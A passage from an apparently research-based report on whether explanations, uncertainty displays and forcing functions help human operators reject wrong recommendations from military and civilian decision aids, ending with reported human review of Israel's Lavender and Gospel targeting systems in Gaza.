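| Plan and reasons | 67% | 13% | 1.6 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 81% | 11% | 2.1 |

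The students refused more of the wrong plans and slightly fewer of the correct ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart. If the note about uncertainty had only made them nervous, they would have refused more plans of both kinds.

Researchers define hits differently. Chen and colleagues count a hit when an operator accepts correct advice and a false alarm when an operator accepts wrong advice. For the fullest display, those rates are 89% and 19%, and d′ is still 2.1. In medical studies, the signal is usually the disease. For example, the Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes a mammography study in which a more transparent aid did not change how many cancers people missed.

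Even with a d′ of 2.1, most refusals can be mistakes if the planner is rarely wrong. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, users who performed as the students did with the fullest display would refuse about 40 of the 50 wrong ones and about 105 of the 950 correct ones. A commander who looked only at the refusals might conclude that checking was a nuisance.

### Separating uncertainty from prediction

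The fullest display in Mercado's experiment combined predictions with uncertainty, so the experiment could not separate their effects. Stowers and colleagues repeated it with a redesigned screen that moved most of the explanation to a panel below the map. All three of their displays gave reasons. The second also gave predictions, and the third added uncertainty to both.

The students again made the best decisions with the fullest display and reported no extra workload, but this time they took significantly longer to decide than with reasons alone. They rated the display with predictions the most usable and the one with uncertainty the least usable. A buyer who chose between these two by user preference would have picked the one with which the students made worse decisions.

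Showing uncertainty did not help in every task. In another Army project, participants monitored a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. The researchers paused the simulation and asked what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. Displaying predictions improved participants' answers about the robot's reasons and future state, but adding information about uncertainty did not improve them further. These participants did not have to accept or refuse a plan, and information about uncertainty may be most useful to people who must decide whether the uncertainty matters.

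### When a time stamp made decisions worse

The clearest counter-example is an experiment with RoboLeader, a simulated agent that helped participants guide a convoy and sometimes recommended changing route. One version of its message contained only the recommendation. Another added a reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third also gave the age of the report behind that reason, such as one hour.

In the first of two experiments, participants had information about the convoy's original route but not about the proposed alternative. Those who saw the reason accepted significantly fewer bad route changes than those who saw only the recommendation, and they did not refuse more good ones. When the display also showed the age of the report, participants accepted about as many bad changes as those who saw only the recommendation.

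This result seems to count against putting dates on military records. The researchers thought the time stamp was ambiguous because fog reported an hour earlier might have lifted since, and participants busy watching for threats had to guess whether it had. A date is easier to use when the reader knows how quickly that sort of information goes out of date. A six-year-old entry for a military depot is clearly old, but an analyst may not know whether a two-day-old report of a parked vehicle is still accurate.

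A display can do part of this interpretation. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which green, yellow and red showed how reliable each input was, with older information rated lower. When the task was demanding, performance fell less among participants who saw the colours than among those who did not. But the designer has to decide when green turns to yellow, and a wrong choice would mislead everyone who relied on the colours.

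Participants in the RoboLeader experiment also reported the least trust with the display that gave only a reason, although they used that display best. They reported the most trust when the display included the age of the report. In Mercado's experiment, however, trust and performance rose together. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for recording which recommendations people accept and refuse.

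In the second RoboLeader experiment, participants could see information about both routes. Giving reasons now made little difference overall, and it seemed to harm the performance of people who had scored as prone to complacency. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* suggests tailoring explanations to the individual operator and what they already know. A simpler reading is that people who can compare the options themselves have less need to be told why the software chose one. For a targeting display, this would favour funding a second picture before a longer explanation.

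### How consistent the benefits are

Bhaskara reviewed five studies, including those by Mercado and Stowers, and found that showing the agent's reasons generally improved performance. Adding more information beyond that sometimes helped and sometimes did harm. The table combines results from that review with others from the Army team's publications.

| Task | Effect on performance | Time and workload |
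|---|---|---|
| Vehicle plans, Mercado and colleagues | Reasons helped, and uncertainty improved refusals further | No increase found |
| Vehicle plans, Stowers and colleagues | Best with uncertainty | Slower decisions, no extra workload |
| Convoy with one known route | Reasons helped, but the age of the report cancelled the gain | No increase found |
| Routes for soldiers on foot with a robot | Reasons saved fuel, but adding predictions used more fuel than reasons alone | More time at each checkpoint |
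| Classifying targets | Sensor accuracy and uncertainty led to more correct classifications | Slower decisions and more workload |

The target-classification study by Helldin and colleagues is closest to the case of an analyst looking at a possible tank, because an automated classifier proposed what each object was. Its users became more accurate but had to spend more time and effort. Mercado's experiment found no significant increase in time or effort, but the same can't be assumed for targeting work. A result of "no significant difference" also doesn't rule out an increase that the experiment failed to detect.

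Later reviews are fairly favourable. Several, including a 2022 systematic review by van de Merwe and colleagues, associate transparency with more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or a greater sense of workload. But what counts as transparency varies a good deal between tasks. One experiment may add a sentence about fog and another a chart of fuel use, and a designer cannot tell from their averaged results which to copy.

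### The Australian experiments

Much of the recent work comes from the psychologist Shayne Loft and his collaborators, who include Australian defence scientists. They also use simulated missions in which an aid recommends which uncrewed vehicles to use. Gegoff and colleagues reported in 2023 that greater transparency led people to use the advice more accurately, without increasing decision time or perceived workload.

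Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, examined how much is at stake in a decision and how often people verify the advice. Checking everything is not always sensible, because an aid exists to reduce the work of evaluating each problem by hand. Recording verification separately from accuracy matters for human control, because two operators may both accept a correct plan, but only an operator who checked it would have had a chance of catching a mistake.

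If some people do better with less information, letting each operator choose how much to see might help. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) compared this arrangement with fixed displays of low and high transparency. Greater transparency again improved accuracy, but letting people choose the level gave no further benefit over a fixed setting.

This is a good reason to show the fuller display by default. Operators who have hidden the reasoning can't tell when it contains a clue, and they are busiest when they most need to look at it. Letting operators choose may still make a screen more pleasant to use, but an optional "show reasoning" button does not by itself meet the need for them to see the reasoning.

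### What the experiments leave untested

The IMPACT project built its control station for trained military personnel, but Mercado and Stowers tested students on simplified versions. Experienced operators might notice a bad plan without being shown the reasons, so the display could help them less. They might also have learned to trust their equipment and read the reasons less carefully. Expert officers did test the Navy's earlier display, but the researchers could not measure the effect of each window separately.

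The students' choices put no lives at risk. Higher stakes could make people check more, but real operations also bring fatigue, noise and pressure from superiors. Bhaskara called for research into whether time pressure or extra work would weaken the benefits of transparency. This gap in the research is serious because the crew of USS Vincennes had correct figures on their consoles and did not read them.

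The students also saw errors far more often than users of a good aid would, which probably kept them alert. Each student saw only three wrong plans with each display, too few to measure how well any individual judged them. The percentages are group averages, and an average of 81% can include people who missed most of the errors they saw.

The largest difference from real targeting is in the evidence available to participants. Mercado's planner made bad recommendations, but the display's supporting information was always accurate, and students also had the messages that exposed each mistake. Those messages were in effect an independent source, which the transparent display helped students to use. An analyst whose database wrongly lists a bus depot as a military site may have no message that exposes the error.

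Some arithmetic gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose that 40% of an aid's errors, an invented share, come from false records that the display repeats. The operator can't distinguish these cases from correct recommendations, and so refuses them at the same 11% rate. If the operator still catches 81% of the other errors, the overall hit rate is

0.6 × 81% + 0.4 × 11% ≈ 53%

With false alarms at 11%, d′ falls from 2.1 to about 1.3. That is lower than the 1.6 the students achieved with reasons alone, when every error was detectable.

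## Experiments on whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

Showing students a planner's reasons mostly helped them refuse its bad plans, but experiments with machine-learning aids have been less encouraging. Most participants are civilians paid a few dollars to work online, labelling reviews, choosing ingredients or identifying aircraft with an AI's help. In several of these experiments, people who saw an explanation followed the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Researchers call following wrong advice overreliance, a form of automation bias.

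### Explanations that make all advice more persuasive

Many early studies reported that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in those studies was usually much better at the task than the people, so they would have improved just by copying its answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used questions on which the AI and an average person did about equally well.

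The researchers recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 who had passed a screening test worked in each condition. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions of the kind used in American law school admission tests. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. For the reviews, people earned five cents for each correct answer and a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

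Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and the rest saw both of these and an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had counted most towards the answer. For law questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when the display also explained the answer. The explanation made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. But when Bansal and colleagues analysed the AI's right and wrong answers separately, they found that explanations of its answer made people more accurate on beer reviews and law questions when the AI was right, and less accurate when it was wrong.

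Book reviews were an exception, where the explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, so the AI's mistakes were easy to spot. The researchers suggest that participants noticed the mistakes and began to rely on the AI less.

Overall accuracy can hide such effects. Suppose, hypothetically, that an explanation makes reviewers 1 percentage point more likely to accept a correct recommendation and 5 points more likely to accept a wrong one. Given 950 correct and 50 wrong recommendations, reviewers would accept nine or ten more of the correct ones and two or three more of the wrong ones. Their accuracy would rise even though they approved more wrong strikes.

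Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the best evidence for the opposite answer, alongside the evidence for the AI's answer, when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

The AI in this experiment is out of date. It got a third of the law questions wrong, and the researchers found no software that could write reasonable explanations for them. Current language models are far better at answering such questions and explaining them, but more fluent explanations have not removed the problem. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues in which ChatGPT's explanations lowered people's accuracy when its answer was wrong. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), researchers added a language model's written analysis to another AI's predictions about people's incomes and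 reoffending. The analysis did not significantly change participants' accuracy or their reliance on the predictions.

### People with AI against the better of the two

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments statistically. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, which is approximately

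g = (average score together − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

The effect size g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores, so that experiments with different scoring systems can be compared. People working with AI scored higher than people alone (g = 0.64), but lower than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). For tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, such as approving or refusing a target, the latter comparison gave a g of −0.27.

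Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to these results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving both less attention in research, but they had too few studies to test whether explanations help with some kinds of AI and not others. A few explanations could also work even if the average effect across very different ones is not significant.

The relative skill of people and AI mattered much more. One of the studies kept the interface and the AI's accuracy the same across several tasks, including these two.

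| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who could recognise the birds apparently knew when to overrule the AI, but those who were close to guessing about the hotel reviews did not know when to overrule it, and their interventions made the results worse. Across all the experiments, people and AI together did better than the better of the two alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), and worse when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

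An experienced analyst looking at a clear picture of a suspected tank is probably like the people identifying birds. The same analyst may be closer to guessing when reviewing a ranking computed from thousands of records, and more tasks will be like this as aids improve.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The results were similar. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on much less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone.

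This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. However, the researchers describe this finding as exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. One would also expect larger gains if the AI is better than the people and the explanations persuade them to follow it, so the finding does not establish that people rejected more of the wrong answers.

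A higher score for the AI does not necessarily mean that armed forces should remove the person, because an average score may count a missed tank and a bombed bus as equal mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues also accept that where law or ethics rules out full automation, the right goal can be for people using AI to do better than people without it.

### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

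*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory of why most explanations fail. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only if it lets the person verify the answer, and that it helps more the easier it makes this check. Many problems are slow to solve but quick to check. Finding out whether three colours are enough for a map in which neighbouring countries must differ can take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished map by looking once at each border.

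As a similar example, suppose an AI recommends exit C of a large maze and explains its choice either by marking a route or by listing the features that influenced it. The features and weights here are invented.

| | Marked route | List of feature weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | A line from the entrance to exit C | "Opposite the entrance: +0.4; few dead ends nearby: +0.3" |
| How the person checks the answer | Follow the line and look for walls | Solve the maze |
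| If the AI is right | The line reaches the exit | The weights look plausible |
| If the AI is wrong | The line crosses a wall | The weights may look just as plausible |

The list may be a completely faithful account of how the AI chose, but someone who wants to know whether exit C is reachable still has to solve the maze. They can quickly check the marked route, even if the AI found its answer some other way and drew the route afterwards. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. They still value faithful explanations for finding faults in a model and for learning over time what it can do.

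A line that crosses a wall proves only that this route to exit C fails. Another might exist, so the person has to go back to searching.

For the suspected tank, a list of feature weights might read "gun barrel +0.4, tracks +0.3, depot nearby +0.2". A button that opens last night's thermal image with the vehicle circled would be closer to the marked route. Strictly speaking, the image would not explain the classifier's output, but the analyst could look in it for a hot engine or a wooden frame without having to search for the picture first.

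A bad explanation can sometimes reveal a wrong answer. If a program diagnoses lung cancer because of a mark outside the lung, a doctor should be suspicious. Fok and Weld expect explanations to reveal errors this way only rarely, because an AI often makes mistakes for believable reasons. An AI can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, and its explanation may then lead people to reject good advice.

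Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies in support of their theory. They judge that the explanation allowed verification in five of these, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 showed such a gain, and in those three a recommendation with a confidence score had been enough to produce it. The pattern is striking, but it is not independent proof, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. Bansal and colleagues had also counted a study of trivia quizzes, which appears to be one of the five, among those without such a gain.

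### Testing the theory with mazes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) test this question more directly. Across five studies, 731 people recruited online tried to find which of a maze's four exits was the true one, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The researchers varied the size of the maze, the form of the explanation and the pay.

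A marked route reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Following the marked line saves a long search in a large maze but little effort in a small one, where the person could easily find the exit anyway.

Directions in words, such as "left, up, right, up", gave the same route but took more work to follow. People who read them accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw that version, so the true rate of accepting wrong answers may well be above zero.

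Money also mattered. In the large mazes, people overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. The researchers conclude that overreliance is partly a choice about effort and not simply a fixed weakness of the human mind. In a simplified form of their account, a check is worth making if

p · B > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, B is the value of catching a mistake, and c is the cost of checking. Assume that the check always works and that the person would otherwise accept the advice. If one answer in five is wrong and a correct answer earns 50 cents, the check is worth 10 cents. If one in 100 is wrong, it is worth half a cent.

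A more accurate aid therefore gives people less reason to check each output, unless checking becomes easier. In targeting, the benefit of catching an error (B) is enormous for the people who might die, but the analyst's own incentives may be different. If a headquarters praises analysts for speed and never reviews their mistakes, they gain little by catching an error (a small B) and lose a lot by taking time to check (a large c).

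The maze studies are a best case for explanations. The researchers ensured that every wrong answer came with a route through a wall, so the explanation always showed that the answer was wrong. The maze on the screen was also the real maze. If the drawing had left out a wall, a route through that wall would have looked possible, much as a citation of an outdated depot entry looks valid.

### Making people think before they accept

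Designers can also try to change how people use an explanation. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and prompts the person to think, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three. One required participants to answer before they saw the AI's answer, then let them revise their own. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer, and the third hid the AI's answer until they clicked a button.

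The 199 participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and choose a substitute. The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in three of every 12 meals. The table gives the share of meals in which people found the right ingredient. The figures for meals in which the AI was right are estimates calculated from the other two columns.

| Condition | All meals | AI wrong | AI right (estimate) |
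|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | 40% |
| AI's answer and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% | 72% |
| AI's answer and explanation with a forcing function | 57% | 27% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its answer and explanation right away found the right ingredient in 8% of meals, compared with 49% for people without any AI. Forcing functions recovered part of the difference, and people followed 48% of wrong suggestions instead of 64%. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

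Buçinca and colleagues did not test AI answers without explanations, so their experiment cannot show how much of the harm came from the explanations and how much from the answers.

Forcing functions did not improve total accuracy, apparently because people also used the AI less when it was right. People found the versions with forcing functions more complex, and they tended to like and trust least the versions that best helped them resist wrong advice. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from forcing functions than others did.

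The balance also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the same percentages held for 1,000 recommendations of which 50 were wrong, a forcing function would stop people from following about eight wrong recommendations and about 48 correct ones. It would be worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation were at least six times as harmful as not following a correct one. That is surely true for a strike near a school but may not be for a choice of patrol route.

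A decision aid can also show evidence for and against several options without recommending any, as the Navy's evidence window did for possible threats. Fok and Weld point out that this keeps people actively involved in reaching the decision but takes them more time and effort.

### Aircraft identification and knowledge of AI

Teaching people about AI is a common alternative to changing the display. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to examine how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as wing shape. They completed five practice rounds and then ten test rounds, each with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

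After answering, participants usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and the advice was randomly right or wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn combined people's familiarity with AI, experience of using it and factual knowledge about it into one score. People with the lowest scores had a 20% predicted chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

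If this is right, a one-hour introduction to AI could make staff more credulous than no course. The evidence is suggestive at best. The measure counts every changed answer, including those where the advice was right and changing was not a mistake. Only 25 participants answered both factual questions correctly, so there is also little data for the top of the scale.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all cases with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. The rates were about 8% and 18% when the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores.

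Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested. They made little distinction between an AI and a human analyst. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, although a real supplier's description of its product might be less reliable than the researchers' label.

The cadets' military education may explain their caution, but the comparison cannot establish that. The cadets had also studied AI more and were better at the task in practice, and the civilians had taken part three years earlier, before ChatGPT became widely known.

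Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of cases, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates distrust. The number of cases is about what one would expect if the researchers had counted every easier round with AI advice, including rounds in which the person's first answer was already right and they had no reason to switch.

The two experiments provide evidence that people under severe time pressure can resist wrong advice when they have formed their own view first and can still see or remember the relevant features, though neither experiment tested explanations.

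### A replica targeting aid in Israel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, is the largest recent study with military personnel, and it varied what the display showed. Researchers built a replica of an AI targeting system. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments. They tended to distrust the AI, especially when a strike would cause heavy harm to civilians, and explanatory features reduced that distrust.

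Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision aid. The gap disappeared when the information was more detailed. The team found no evidence of automation bias, and Shereshevsky criticises legal scholars for assuming it without testing.

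This is important evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to machines. But it concerns whether people approve more strikes when a machine recommends them than when a person does. Two groups that approve equally often may both approve too many. If detailed information made people more willing to follow the AI, that helped when the recommendation was sound but was dangerous when it was not. Explanations affected Bansal's volunteers in the same two ways.

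The abstract also reports that the explanatory features led to more thoughtful evaluation. To test whether thoughtful evaluation catches mistakes, researchers would have to include recommendations they know are wrong and count how many people reject them.

### From volunteers to trained staff under pressure

The results from the cadets and the Israeli personnel suggest that trained staff would follow wrong advice less readily than the worst figures from online volunteers imply. Expertise protects people less when they can't easily judge the answer themselves. *VArify* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which specialists in knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) could still trust a language model's wrong answers too much when helpful-looking diagrams accompanied them.

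People would probably over-rely more on an aid that is rarely wrong. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested decision support in medical emergencies with three wrong recommendations out of 12, a compromise between measuring overreliance and keeping participants from distrusting the system. A useful military aid should be wrong much less often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

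Analysts also receive less feedback than Bansal's volunteers did, and may never learn what a destroyed vehicle was. The volunteers learned after every question whether they had been right, which gave them a chance to discover where the AI was weak.

Time pressure should make evidence that people can read at a glance more useful and everything else less useful. Written directions did not measurably help the maze-solvers, and a paragraph of reasons would probably help an analyst with ten seconds even less. A compulsory 30-second wait would have taken half the time the Patriot crew had before firing on the Tornado. Asking people for their own judgement first is more practical for quick tasks, such as naming an aircraft, than for searching through weeks of video.

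The findings on checks that take little effort should carry over best where the evidence is independent of the aid's data and staff have time to examine it and permission to reject the aid's advice. They are unlikely to carry over where the display only repeats the record that misled the aid.

Fok and Weld object to calling reliance appropriate only when the advice turns out to be right, because nobody knows that at the time. They would ask whether the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999%, it is reasonable to follow the AI even in the rare case where it fails. This standard is fairer when commanders judge an analyst after a mistake. It is a poor standard for choosing between displays, because testers in a trial know which recommendations are wrong and can count how many of those people accept.

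## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence officers used two decision aids to find targets in Gaza. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Most of the public evidence about how officers reviewed these outputs comes from anonymous Israeli sources, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes much of it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* (2024), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the IDF's systems.

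### How the systems produce a target

In November 2023, the journalist Yuval Abraham first described the Gospel's role in the war in *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. Seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence told him that the system's recommendations included attacks on the homes of suspected militants. One former officer said that a person looked at each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". Another source, who prepared targets, described working through a checklist and being judged by how many targets the unit produced.

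On 2 November 2023 the IDF's spokesperson said the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that the new system generated 100 a day in 2021.

A Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald republished in 2024, adds technical detail from more than a dozen people. The Gospel combines estimates from hundreds of smaller programs. One searched satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging for buried rockets. An analyst can look at such a photograph and disagree with the program, but cannot tell from a photograph whether a man belongs to an armed group.

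The main source on Lavender is Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets. They said that engineers gave the program data on known militants, and that it searched the rest of the population for the same characteristics. Almost everyone in Gaza received a rating from 1 to 100, and anyone above a chosen threshold became a potential target. Three people told the Post that being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address or phone number could raise the rating.

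In *“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”*, an interview about their research, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) identify the method as positive-unlabelled learning. The program has a small set of confirmed members and a large set of people nobody has labelled. Its score measures how closely a person resembles the confirmed members. Woodcock and Rehak rely partly on the press investigations, so they don't independently confirm them.

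Resemblance is not the same as a probability of membership. In the simplest version of the method, an engineer converts one to the other with

P(member | data) = P(on the list | data) / c

where c is the share of all members who are on the confirmed list. Suppose that 4% of people with a certain pattern of phone use are on the list. If the list contains a tenth of all members, about 40% of the people with that pattern are members. If it contains a fifth, only about 20% are. Nobody can know c exactly without knowing how many members remain undiscovered. The formula also assumes that members on the list behave like those who are not. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war, so this assumption may have been weakest for the people the army most wanted to find. It is not publicly known whether Lavender's engineers made this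 correction.

### What reviewers reportedly checked

The Post's sources say that before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. Abraham reports that about two weeks into the war, the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists and stopped requiring officers to find out why the program had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence.

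For suspected junior militants, his sources said, the only remaining identity check was whether the target was male. The army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. made this check by listening for a male voice. He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A separate estimate of civilian deaths followed. Two of the officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant during those weeks.

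| Reported claim | Who made it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four of Abraham's six sources; B. called it the peak | The IDF denied that such a kill list existed |
| Reviews took about 20 seconds | B., describing his own work | The Post reported that vetting took from three minutes to five hours |
| Reviewers checked only that the target was male | Several of Abraham's sources | A person told the Post that this was true "at certain times" |
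| About 10% of those marked were errors | Abraham's sources, citing an internal check | The results of the check are not public |

The 20-second figure is therefore one officer's estimate and should not be read as an average for the whole army. The Post's longer times may describe other units, other weeks or more important targets. Its sources also said that checks declined in stages. At the start of the war the army cut the required pieces of human-derived intelligence from two to one, and some poorly trained soldiers then attacked people without any corroboration. One source said, "The problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work."

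Some of Abraham's sources defended the quick reviews. One said that in war it was not worth an officer's time to investigate a junior militant, and that the army had to live with the errors. B. trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". This is a serious argument because a grieving reviewer might approve more strikes.

A shortage of staff does not fully explain the quick reviews. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock at the centre that produced targets. Spending half an hour reviewing each of 37,000 people would take 18,500 hours, or about 62 hours per soldier. Many of the soldiers had other work, including handling the Gospel's proposals, so the delay would have been longer, but still a matter of weeks.

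### Where the 10% came from

Before the army approved Lavender's lists, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the program had selected. They found the program 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then used this test of the whole system instead of checking people individually.

Chance matters little in a sample of that size. If the staff checked 400 people, the true accuracy probably lay between 87% and 93%. Their definition of "correct" matters more. Someone can be affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, without belonging to its military wing. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If the staff used the same loose definition when they checked the sample, they would have counted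 some civilians as correctly identified.

The threshold also changed. B. said that officers attacked people with lower ratings on days without enough targets, and that broader definitions brought in police and civil defence staff. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20,000 people score above 80 and 90% of them are militants. Lowering the threshold to 70 adds 17,000 people, of whom 60% are militants. The list now has 37,000 names, but its accuracy has fallen to about 76%, and 8,800 of the people on it are not militants.

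There is reason to suspect that something like this happened. If 90% of 37,000 people were militants, Lavender had found 33,300 of them. +972 Magazine put Israel's estimate of Hamas's membership at about 30,000. Even if Hamas and Islamic Jihad had 35,000 members between them, Lavender would have had to find 95% of them. It seems more likely that the error rate was above 10% when the list was longest, or that "militant" had come to include people outside the armed groups. This is an inference from rough estimates, not a measured error rate.

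### The IDF's account

The IDF rejects the claim that a program chose whom to attack. In its reply to the Guardian in April 2024, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources and said it was not a list of confirmed militants whom forces could attack. The IDF denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It also said its directives required analysts to verify independently that each target was lawful.

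The fullest official description is *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), published in June 2024 and updated on 19 October 2026. According to this account, the Gospel suggests objects that deserve an analyst's attention. The analyst then independently examines the "basis and validity" of the suggestion, using its sources and any other relevant information. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Neither the Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for identifying a target.

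These statements describe rules, while Abraham's sources described practice, so both could be accurate if officers broke the rules or superiors waived them. But the two accounts conflict directly over Lavender's purpose. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli colonel described a machine that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the colonel said, adding that people made the final decisions. He may have been describing a different program, or "Lavender" may refer both to a database and to software that scores the people in it.

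The argument resumed in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary whose title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, present it as testimony from people responsible for the killing of civilians. Fabian (2026), in a Hebrew commentary for the news site Zman Yisrael, counts 24 such witnesses but criticises the film for doubtful sourcing and missing context. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that on 1 October the IDF called the film riddled with factual errors and denied having let AI select targets. In the October update to its account, the IDF repeats that an analyst must assess the intelligence before anyone can propose a target.

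Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, compared the earlier press and IDF accounts and found that they partly agree. In both, software draws attention to possible targets and a person approves them. How much checking took place in between remains in dispute.

### Source information that did not reach commanders

The IDF's description of the Gospel implies that an analyst can see the sources behind a suggestion. The Post reported that analysts could "double-click" to see the information that had led to a prediction. The IDF does not describe what the screen shows, so it is unclear whether analysts also see dates, confidence or contrary evidence.

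A link to the sources helps only if officers open it, and they have little reason to do so if headquarters asks for more targets and requires them to check only that the target's voice is male. Their failure to open it need not be due to automation bias. The replica experiment with Israeli personnel found no evidence of that bias, but its participants were free to decide, whereas Abraham's sources said that superiors had essentially asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order.

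The link also stopped at the analyst. Reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told the Post, and he was not sure that the people preparing the reports knew the difference. Commanders therefore could not tell which findings needed a second look, so their approval added less protection than a list of signatures would suggest.

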